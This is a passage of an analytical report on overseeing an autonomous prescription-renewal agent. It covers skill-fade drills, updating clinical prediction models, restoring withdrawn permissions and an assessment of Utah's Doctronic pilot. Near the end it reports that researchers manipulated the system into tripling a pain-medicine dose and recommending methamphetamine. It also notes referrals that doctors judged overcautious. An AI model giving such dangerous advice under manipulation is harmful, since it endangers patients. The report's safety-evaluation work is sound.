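If the agent works well for two years, some clinicians will have handled few ordinary renewals themselves. The best-known recent evidence that this could matter comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

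The study was observational, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the later period, which is also below the earlier rate without it. That could mean the patients were different, or the doctors had become less attentive in general. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The result is a good reason to measure staff skill, but it is weak evidence of how fast that skill fades.

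Research on pilots suggests which skills to measure. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, but many had trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a clinician who has stopped doing renewals will probably still know the right dose but may be slower to notice that a drug is missing from the list.

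### Removing the agent on purpose

A hospital can find out whether its staff can take over by switching the agent off on a day when nothing is wrong. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose this in *A-CPES* for agents that help run electricity grids. At their two highest levels of autonomy, the operator would have to hold periodic "unplug-the-agent" drills and measure whether the staff on duty can do the work in the normal time. If the staff failed, the agent would lose its level even if its own performance were perfect, because measuring the agent's performance can't show that people's skills are fading. They base the idea on the drills that grid operators already hold for equipment failures. They give no data, and nobody seems to have published results from such a drill with a language-model agent.

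In a one-day drill, the invented hospital would handle all 200 renewals without the agent. If unaided clinicians get 1% of familiar renewals wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong, the drill would cause 0.85 extra errors and cost about $5,100 in errors and staff time, not counting the unfamiliar cases. Four drills a year would cost about $20,400, or 11% of what the hospital saves by letting the agent act alone. To prevent some of the errors, the agent could run silently during the drill, and a pharmacist could review every disagreement between it and the clinicians before patients collect their medicines.

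One day is too short to measure the staff's error rate, since 200 renewals would contain only a few errors. It can show how many people turned up, how long each renewal took, how large the backlog was by evening, and whether anyone still had access to the systems they needed. The hospital could also test judgement by planting about 20 faulty requests, as it does when checking its reviewers.

The drills should include difficult conditions, because staff who cope on a quiet day may not cope in January with three people off sick. Zhang and colleagues also want drill records from rare operating conditions before an agent gets their highest level. If the staff can clear only 120 renewals in a day, the hospital can train more people, or let the agent handle few enough drugs alone that the staff could take all of that work back.

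## Updating the agent and restoring permission

While people do the agent's work, the hospital has to fix the fault and decide when to restore the agent's permission. If the fault is in a prediction model that the agent consults, statisticians can choose from well-studied repairs, which range from changing one number to building a new model. A language model has no equivalent of the smallest repairs, so it usually has to be tested again after a fix.

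### Five sizes of repair

Many clinical prediction models are logistic regressions. They give each patient a score

Z = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ,

where the x's are facts such as age, the β's are their weights and α is the intercept. The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, describe the first three updates below. The other two go further.

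| Update | New score | Numbers to estimate | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | a + Z | 1 | Risks that are all too high or too low |
| New intercept and slope | a + b × Z | 2 | Risks that are also too extreme or too moderate |
| Re-estimated predictors | a + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ | p + 1 | Predictors whose effects have changed |
| New predictor | The same, plus c × the new predictor | p + 2 | Something the model left out |
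| Full redevelopment | New choice of predictors and type of model | Many | A model that no longer suits its purpose |

The first two are forms of recalibration, which keeps the predictors' relative weights, so patients stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows that re-estimation can change a model much more. In a model of IVF success, recalibration reduced the weight for treatment type from 0.216 to 0.161, in proportion to all the others, while re-estimation reduced it to −0.006, which is almost no effect.

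Suppose the invented hospital tries its adverse-event model at a second clinic, where the average predicted risk is 4% but 8% of patients have an adverse event. The intercept has to rise by about

logit(0.08) − logit(0.04) = −2.44 + 3.18 = 0.74.

A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a logit of −2.20. Adding 0.74 gives −1.46, or a risk of about 19%. The agent may renew alone when the predicted risk is below 10%, and after the update only patients whose old prediction was below about 5% meet that limit. Before the update, the agent would have renewed alone for some patients with a real risk of almost 19%.

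This shortcut is exact only if every patient has the same predicted risk. If 800 patients had a prediction of 2% and 200 had 12%, adding 0.74 would raise the average to only 7.7%, and the hospital would need to add 0.78 to reach 8%. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* uses a cruder version that compares the event rates in the old and new populations, which assumes that the two are otherwise alike. In a prostate cancer example from Vergouwe and colleagues, that version would have given a change of about 1.4 instead of the correct 2.58. Fitting the intercept to the new patients' data is safer.

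A new intercept also does not change the spread of the predictions. In *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk*, a model predicted an average pneumonia risk of 6.4%, but 10.6% of patients developed it. Correcting the intercept left the calibration slope at about 0.6, so the high predictions were still too high relative to the low ones.

### Choosing among them

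A larger update always fits the new data at least as well as a smaller one, partly by fitting chance patterns that won't recur (overfitting). Vergouwe and colleagues' closed testing procedure accepts a larger update only if it fits much better than chance would explain. Each test uses the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods (a measure of fit).

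1. Compare the re-estimated model with the original, using p + 1 degrees of freedom. If it isn't significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the new-intercept version, using p degrees of freedom. If it isn't significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the version that has a new intercept and slope, using p − 1 degrees of freedom. If it isn't significantly better, use that version. If it is, use the re-estimated model.

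Running the tests in this order keeps the chance of a needless update near the chosen level, usually 5%, though it is slightly higher in small samples.

The prostate model predicted which cancers were harmless. Of the 409 patients used to develop it, 20% had a harmless cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men in a screening programme. The first test was highly significant (a statistic of 326 on 8 degrees of freedom) but the second was not (7.3 on 7), so the procedure changed only the intercept. Re-estimating all seven predictors would have reduced the slope from about 1 to 0.86, or to 0.76 if only the first 100 men had been available.

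The procedure tests whether an update improves the model's fit, but a better fit may not change any decision. With data on 2,019 feverish children, the procedure selected re-estimation for a model of serious infections, which raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.77. The hospital should also check how many patients an update would move across the 10% threshold.

Some methods fall between recalibrating and re-estimating. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, 2017) recalibrate first, then let each weight move away from its recalibrated value, with a penalty for moving far. Adding a predictor calls for similar restraint, because Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (*Improving prediction models with new markers*, 2016) found that re-estimating every weight at once led to overfitting.

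### Evidence that small updates often win

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested five updating strategies on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on US patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, using only the latest quarter's patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

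| Strategy | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing procedure | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Re-estimate every time | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Re-estimation had to fit 15 numbers to each quarter's data, which included about 60 deaths. The resulting slope of 0.02 means the differences between patients' predicted risks were nearly meaningless. The closed testing procedure also did badly because it chose re-estimation 5 of 24 times. When the researchers re-estimated from the latest eight quarters instead of one, the Brier score improved to 0.113, matching recalibration. So re-estimation can work, but it needs much more data.

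In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the score overestimated risk in three of the four. They then updated the score using data from each new survey, varying the sample from 250 to 4,000 students and repeating each experiment 50 times.

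With 250 students, of whom only about 19 to 27 had reported an attempt, changing the intercept beat re-estimation in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Re-estimation lowered the AUC by about 0.04. A new intercept gave close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 students, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. This was a favourable case for small updates, because the calibration slope had stayed near 1 and only the average prediction was off.

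In 2021 the old score was still well calibrated, and updating it with small samples mostly added random error. Measuring a model's performance in the new data before changing anything would avoid this, and Debray and colleagues repeat that standard recommendation. Replacing the 2015 score with one built on the immediately preceding survey wasn't reliably better either, giving close calibration in only one of three surveys.

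A third study provides weaker support. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted serious aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames the arteries. They built the model at a hospital in Suzhou, where 2.4% of patients had such aneurysms, and tested it at one in Fuzhou, where 9.7% did. Because aneurysms were rarer in Suzhou, the model should have predicted too few cases in Fuzhou, but it predicted almost five times as many as occurred. The researchers had increased the share of aneurysm cases in the training data to 49%, so the uncorrected model overestimated risk everywhere.

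A new intercept brought the number of predicted cases into line with the 43 that occurred, but this was guaranteed because the researchers fitted it to the same 443 children they used to check it. The slope stayed near 0.7. The Brier score improved from 0.241 to 0.089, but giving every child the same 9.7% risk would have scored slightly better, at 0.088. The study shows that a small update can correct the average predicted risk. It didn't try re-estimation, so it doesn't show that a small update works better than a larger one.

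Updates can also go out of date. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) recalibrated a pneumonia model using data from 30,343 Kenyan children admitted from 2014 to 2018 (*Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*). The error in the intercept fell from 0.81 to 0.04, but rose to 0.13 among children admitted in the next three years.

### Models that update themselves

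The COVID-19 models described earlier, from *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, updated themselves whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk in the latest 2,000 patients exceeded 3 percentage points. Over 25,677 patients, the main model's gap was 11.9 points without updates, 2.1 when each update changed only the intercept, 1.6 when it changed the intercept and slope, and 1.4 when it re-estimated the predictors.

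Re-estimation did well here because it had more data, with roughly 200 deaths in a window of 2,000 patients, and the model had only six predictors. The simulation was also more realistic than the lung transplant comparison, because it waited 28 days for each patient's outcome before using it in an update. Schnellinger and colleagues used one-year outcomes to update the model for the very next quarter, before a real hospital would have had them. But the COVID-19 system ran on stored records, and the researchers chose its settings partly on the same data, so it might do somewhat worse in live use.

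An automatic update also needs outcome data that account for what clinicians did in response to the model's warnings. If the hospital doesn't have such data, a person should approve each update.

### What carries over to agents

Recalibrating the agent's confidence rating is a small update of the same kind. It changes which renewals go to a clinician but not what the agent does with the ones it handles itself, so the hospital can list and check the past renewals that the update would have rerouted.

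A language model that picks the wrong dose can't be fixed by correcting an intercept, as a regression model sometimes can. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, found established updating methods for regression models but none for deep neural networks. A new base model, prompt or tool can change the agent's behaviour on any request, including those it used to get right, so the agent needs new validation after each change.

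The closest equivalent to a small update is a change outside the model, such as repairing a stale medication feed or taking one drug off the list, and it is worth trying first. If an engineer rewrites the prompt until 20 failed cases succeed, the new prompt may work for those cases and few others, much as a model re-estimated on a small sample can overfit it. Ma and colleagues measured this for a prediction score, but no study seems to have done so for agents.

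Frequent updates can keep an agent under review for much of the time. If a supplier replaced its model every two months and testing took 19 days, the hypothetical agent would spend almost a third of its time under review. It is better to run the new version in shadow mode while the old one keeps working, but this requires a contract that keeps the old version available.

### How much old evidence to keep

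Statisticians can give old data partial weight when they update a model. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) tests a Bayesian method that uses the old estimates as the starting point for the new ones. A "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1 controls how much the old estimates count. At 0.5, their variance doubles, so they count for about half as much. In simulations the method did well even with few events, while re-estimating from new data alone made the estimates jump between periods. On real British COVID-19 records, no method was best overall.

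Giving old cases partial weight is risky when the system has changed. Suppose the hypothetical hospital has 20,000 checked renewals from the old version, with 100 errors, and the new version makes 15 errors in its first 1,000. The new version's error rate is 1.5%, but pooling both versions' cases gives 115 errors in 21,000, or 0.55%, which looks acceptable. Even if each old case counts for only a tenth of a new one, the pooled rate is 0.83%.

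The hospital should therefore keep the old cases but discard the old model's results on them. A stored renewal and its correct answer are still useful after a model change, unless the guidelines have changed.

| What changed | Evidence to keep | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of a risk or rating | The agent's results on renewals | Calibration in later patients, and a check of cases that cross the threshold |
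| Guideline for one drug | Results for the other 59 drugs | New answers and tests for that drug |
| Prompt, tool or base model | Old cases and correct answers | Results from the new version, on old and new cases |
| Hospital or clinic | Earlier results, as a reason to run a trial | Local results |

Checking the new version on the 20,000 old cases takes pharmacists little time, because they only have to look at the answers that changed. Suppose it corrects 60 of the 100 old errors and makes 60 new ones. The error rate is still 0.5%, but if 40 of the new errors involve one drug, the hospital should keep that drug under review. To rerun old cases fairly, the hospital needs each patient's record and tool results as they were on the day of the original case. It also needs fresh cases, because engineers may have adjusted the new version until it did well on the old ones.

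### Changes agreed in advance

Regulators have the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. If every update needed a new application, a manufacturer might not fix a deteriorating model. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan contains the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

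The FDA published a draft of its guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). In August 2025 it issued the latest version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can make the changes its plan covers without a new application for each one, but some modifications still require one.

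Even if its agent isn't a medical device, the invented hospital could write a similar plan, such as "Staff may change the intercept of the adverse-event model each quarter, using at least 100 recent events, if this improves calibration in later patients. The total change since validation may not exceed 0.3." This plan would rightly not allow the increase of 0.74 at the second clinic, because a model that predicts half the actual harm needs investigation.

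A plan works well for changes that the hospital can describe precisely, but nobody can describe in advance how a supplier's next base model will behave. The plan can only list the tests the model must pass, and it will miss any fault the tests don't cover.

### Small updates that add up

A series of acceptable updates can still produce an unacceptable model. Suppose the invented hospital accepts any new version whose error rate is at most 0.05 percentage points higher than the version it replaces. If every update raised the rate by the full 0.05 points, it would rise from 0.5% to 0.65% after three updates, which is above the 0.625% limit, and to 1% after ten.

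In 2021 Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this problem, which they called bio-creep, a term from drug trials. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that didn't control the error rate across the whole series of updates. Rules that controlled this error rate reduced bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

Harmful updates can also pass by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a harmful update, and a supplier proposes ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. The hospital should compare each new version with the previous one, the originally validated version and the fixed error limit. It should also keep the original version so that it can go back to it if necessary.

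### Restoring permission

After its permission is withdrawn, a repaired agent should restart at a lower permission level, even if the repair looks obvious. In the hypothetical hospital, the agent would first run on stored cases, then draft renewals for clinicians to sign.

The next step is to test the updated agent on the cases that caused the withdrawal, since the same fault can return, as it did when Waymo's cars went back to freeways. Suppose the agent lost its permission after three wrong renewals for patients who cut their tablets in half. It should now get those three right every time the hospital runs them, but passing is weak evidence that the fault is fixed, because the engineers had seen those cases when they updated the agent. The hospital also needs similar cases that the engineers haven't seen. With no errors in 300 of them, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. If only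 two such requests arrived each day, collecting 300 would take five months. In the meantime, the hospital could restore permission for other drugs and have clinicians handle renewals for the ones that people commonly split.

The hospital then needs new local evidence on ordinary renewals, which it can get by using the promotion test described earlier with 2,000 newly checked renewals. This takes about 12 days and costs about $6,120 if the agent was fine all along.

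An agent that fails shouldn't retake the test unchanged. With a true error rate of 1%, it has about a 4% chance of passing a single attempt, but about an 18% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The hospital should require a real change to the agent before each new attempt, or count all the results from the same version together.

If the agent passes, it can release familiar renewals for a week while a clinician checks each one the same evening. It can then go back to acting alone, with random audits. Before it does, the owner of the permission should update the versions in the applicability statement, store new answers for the nightly fingerprint test and set a new expiry date. Otherwise the software will compare the repaired agent with the one it replaced, and may withdraw the permission again on the first night.

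## Assessing a real case: automated prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has the closest real equivalent of the invented hospital's agent. Residents can ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions, and the system may eventually do this without a doctor. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah can temporarily waive such rules while a company tests a new technology. The state has published the contract, the drug list and some early results, enough to judge most of the steps described so far.

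### How the service works

A patient proves who they are and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The software matches the name and drug, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it decides to renew, the pharmacy receives a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

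The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. It lists 192 drugs in nine groups, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. The state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The system may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose.

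A case goes to a doctor automatically if it exceeds a preset complexity threshold, the information conflicts, the patient may be having a problem with the medicine, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. If the software can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label, it refuses the request, so at least in these cases it treats an unknown value as outside the permitted conditions.

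This is a better applicability statement than most because anyone can look up whether a drug is on the list, and a computer can enforce the list. But the contract has no age range, no limits on kidney function and no version number for the AI, and it doesn't state the complexity thresholds.

The list also names the drugs Doctronic wanted to cover, with little evidence that the system could renew them safely. The main evidence in the company's proposal was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether a five-year-old prescription is still right. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had cited more than 99% agreement between the AI and doctors on prescriptions, a figure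 that may come from the same study.

### Which phase the pilot is in

The contract sets out three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone to the pharmacy. In the third, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. These phases are close to the stages proposed for the invented hospital, but they don't include a period in shadow mode.

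Each of the nine drug groups now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state changed the contract, so the original version is out of date on this point. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to complete 250 renewals in each group before moving on. It was right about the number but probably wrong that all nine groups have to reach it together.

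Accounts of the second phase also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says random sampling of about 10% starts straight after the first 250. The contract and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) both put sampling in the third phase, and the state's list of contract changes doesn't mention moving it. The second phase therefore seems to require full review after release, unless the state has agreed otherwise in writing. It is unclear whether the 1,000 cases are now a total or a number for each group.

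If 2% of renewals were wrong, doctors reviewing all 1,000 could catch about 20 errors, while a 10% sample would contain about two.

The first phase probably still applies to most or all of the drugs. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in that phase around August, seven months after it began. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals from January to September, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of figures that the radio station KUER published in October. If those are the renewals that count, at most two of the nine groups could have reached 250. At that rate, it would take nearly three years for all nine to get there, and a rarely used group, such as eye drops, could take much longer.

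Press reports that the system already prescribes autonomously are therefore misleading. TechTarget, for example, writes that the pilot uses the system to renew prescriptions autonomously, but also writes in the same article that the AI's recommendations went to a doctor.

The original contract ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and could continue only if the state extended it. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, so the state presumably extended it. The expiry date is a strength of the scheme, provided the state reviews new evidence before extending the contract.

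### What the results show

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Here are the same percentages applied to 1,000 requests.

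| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI referred the case, doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| AI referred the case, doctor thought this was overcautious | 87 |

Doctronic has publicly cited the 97% as agreement with human doctors. The figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, and so could only raise it. If a second doctor had reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, the same share the first doctor questioned overall, that would have added 59 disputed cases.

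The 91% figure may instead be too harsh on the AI. The second doctor sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that some of the first doctor's objections reflected personal preference. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* addresses this by asking companies to compare how often doctors disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. That would require two doctors to judge the same randomly chosen cases independently.

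The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. They may have been fair, but the company benefits when they agree with its product, and they were judging recommendations the AI had already made.

In the figures published in October, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, about a quarter, although it had recommended renewal in 72% of the cases in the earlier results. The two percentages are hard to compare because they probably have different denominators. Many patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list, and the earlier results may leave those requests out. The service is evidently handling a far smaller share of requests by itself than 72% suggests.

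Doctors flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If these were among the roughly 600 renewals the AI completed, the rate is just over 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.7%. That is well above the invented hospital's error limit of 0.625%. With that hospital's figures for review, a 2.2% error rate would justify letting the AI act alone only if the average error cost less than about $870. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early state update, rated the disagreements up to then from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A similar rating for each of the 13 would be more useful than another overall percentage.

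Doctronic also reports no adverse events. This is reassuring about the first phase, when the AI and a doctor worked together, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the 13 patients if no doctor had checked. The contract also only requires the company to report harms it becomes aware of.

### What 250 cases can show

Reviewing 250 cases is a reasonable way to find common faults, such as misread labels or a question that patients misunderstand, but it gives weak evidence about rare ones. Even with no errors in the 250 cases, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.19%, by the calculation used earlier. A dangerous situation that comes up once in 1,000 renewals has only a 22% chance of appearing among them.

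The move to 250 cases per group was therefore a big improvement, since it raised the total from 250 to 2,250. But the groups are broad. The cardiovascular group has about 40 drugs, so 250 cases average about six per drug, and the common drugs will account for most of the cases. The group could pass on its record with statins, which are fairly low-risk, and the AI could then renew spironolactone without supervision, even though that drug can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The "inflammation and pain" group includes asthma inhalers, cough medicine and prednisone, a steroid with serious long-term side effects.

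Grouping drugs by what could go wrong and the information the system needs would be better. Drugs that depend on kidney function could form one group, and drugs that cause bleeding could form another. The state has nearly created the bleeding group already by putting five blood thinners, including aspirin, in a group of their own.

### What the system can't see

The AI asks patients whether they have had the right blood tests, but it may not have access to the results. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues noted that Doctronic's public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. According to Nonalgorithmic, they also wrote that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

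This is the most serious weakness in the pilot. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated since the last appointment may feel well and answer every question honestly. No information conflicts, so no trigger applies. Doctors' reviews may also miss the problem, because the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had collected. If a doctor and the AI made the same mistake, it would appear as agreement in the published results.

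The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record could add, including kidney and liver results, blood pressure, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. It then considers three options: require Doctronic to obtain the record or arrange a free video appointment before any renewal, require it to recommend one of these steps and document why patients decline, or change nothing. The office recommended the second option.

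Its main argument is that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Covering doctors approve batches of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based only on their dispensing records. A strict rule would also shut out many people who need the service most, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

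The comparison with current practice is fair but not conclusive. The memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are what Doctronic treats. It also relies on the drug list excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic notes that both need blood tests for safe use.

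The memo proposed the kind of checks the invented hospital would write. For two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the office wanted current laboratory values on file before each release, along with questions about bleeding. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. However, the state's list of contract changes mentions only the two deleted drugs and the new rule for the first phase, so it isn't clear whether the blood-test rules are in force.

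A simpler solution would be to split the list. The AI could eventually renew drugs by itself if they need no recent test, and send the others to a doctor unless it has the test result. Patients without a regular doctor would still get quick renewals of antihistamines, most inhalers and many other drugs.

### No pass mark and no way back

The contract lists benchmarks for each phase. The first phase's benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions that doctors agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed.

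None of these sets a numeric threshold, so the office decides whether a 91% agreement rate passes or fails. According to the state's FAQ, clinical pilots ordinarily have to meet a numeric agreement rate, and a pilot that misses a benchmark can't advance. That would be a good rule, but Doctronic's contract doesn't specify the rate, and the published changes don't add one.

The approval rate is also a poor benchmark for safety, because a system can raise it by referring fewer patients to a doctor. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" in response to the referrals that doctors thought overcautious. Those referrals were about 9% of all cases. Reducing them might be an improvement, since unnecessary referrals delay treatment, but with a looser threshold the system would probably also fail to refer some patients who do need a doctor.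 The contract doesn't require new testing after such a change.

There is also no rule for sending the system back to an earlier phase. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can ask for more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the contract ends if the plan isn't good enough. Either side can also end the contract at any time for any reason. The state could also amend the terms by agreement to restore full review. But nobody has decided in advance what result would trigger that change, and an official who has to choose between sending a mild letter and closing the whole service may wait too long.

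Monitoring in the third phase could cover very few cases. At the volume seen so far, reviewing 5% to 10% of renewals would mean three to seven reviews a month. The cumulative-sum alarm described earlier needs about 520 reviewed cases to detect a rise in errors from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would take more than six years. A larger service would produce more reviews, but the state should set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

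The pilot has some safeguards that don't depend on sampling. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a doctor, and a second language model is meant to review every conversation. The second model might miss the same things as the first, but a pharmacist has independent information if they know the patient.

### The objections and the case for continuing

On 20 April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the program. (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report by Perrone (2026), dates their letter to March.) They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, notice side effects and ask whether the drug still works, so patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years. They also objected that they had learned of the program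 only after its launch.

The state refused the next day. It replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care, and that independent clinicians had vetted the plan before launch. It also pointed out that patients must see a doctor, in person or by video, at regular intervals.

The state was right that full review made an emergency suspension unnecessary. But its answer covers only the first phase, and the board's argument applies mainly to what comes after it. The American College of Physicians (2026) took a more moderate position in June, asking the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. By summer the state had set up a joint working group with the board, which seems better than exchanging letters.

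Axios reports that researchers tricked the system behind the service into tripling a pain medicine dose and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, and that flaws remained after they told the company. The state accepts that the system is vulnerable to deliberate attack, but says that its guardrails make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs. For renewals, the risk depends mainly on whether ordinary software compares each prescription with the old one before release. If it does, the dose will stay the same even if a patient manipulates the chatbot.

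The company's case is also substantial. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The state's memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Late renewals can harm patients, just as wrong ones can, and the board didn't account for that harm in its letter. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, considers most of the drugs low-risk, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), though she warns that approval for one use can quickly lead to others. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to the list and has talked to regulators in Arizona.

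So far, however, the state has no robust evidence that the pilot helps patients take their medicine. It planned to measure most benefits in later phases, after establishing safety. Because access is the main reason for accepting any extra risk, the state could start sooner by comparing how many days patients go without medicine with and without the service.

Responsibility for renewals should be clearer. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but under the contract the state's licensing division won't act against a doctor merely for being named. In May the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company has malpractice insurance. But a named doctor who has nothing to lose from a bad renewal has less reason to stop the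 system than the owner of a permission should have.

### Later contracts and outside evaluators

Utah's contract with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, fixes some of these problems. The comparison below is based on a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, in nine groups | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, excluding benzodiazepines and antipsychotics |
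| Review before release | 250 prescriptions in each group | First 250 requests |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Above 98% |
| Review after release | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Above 99% |
| Automatic referral to a clinician | Complexity, conflicting information, possible problems with the medicine | Suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy |

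Legion's hard stops are easier to test than Doctronic's general triggers. An auditor can pose as a pregnant patient and see whether the system stops, but can't easily check whether it detects "clinical complexity".

The pass marks are also strict. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, and a system that doctors disagreed with 3% of the time would have only about a 13% chance of passing. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail by a wide margin, and its more generous figure of 97% would probably fail too. These terms show that the state can write numerical standards into a contract, but they don't show that Legion's system is safer, because the services cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

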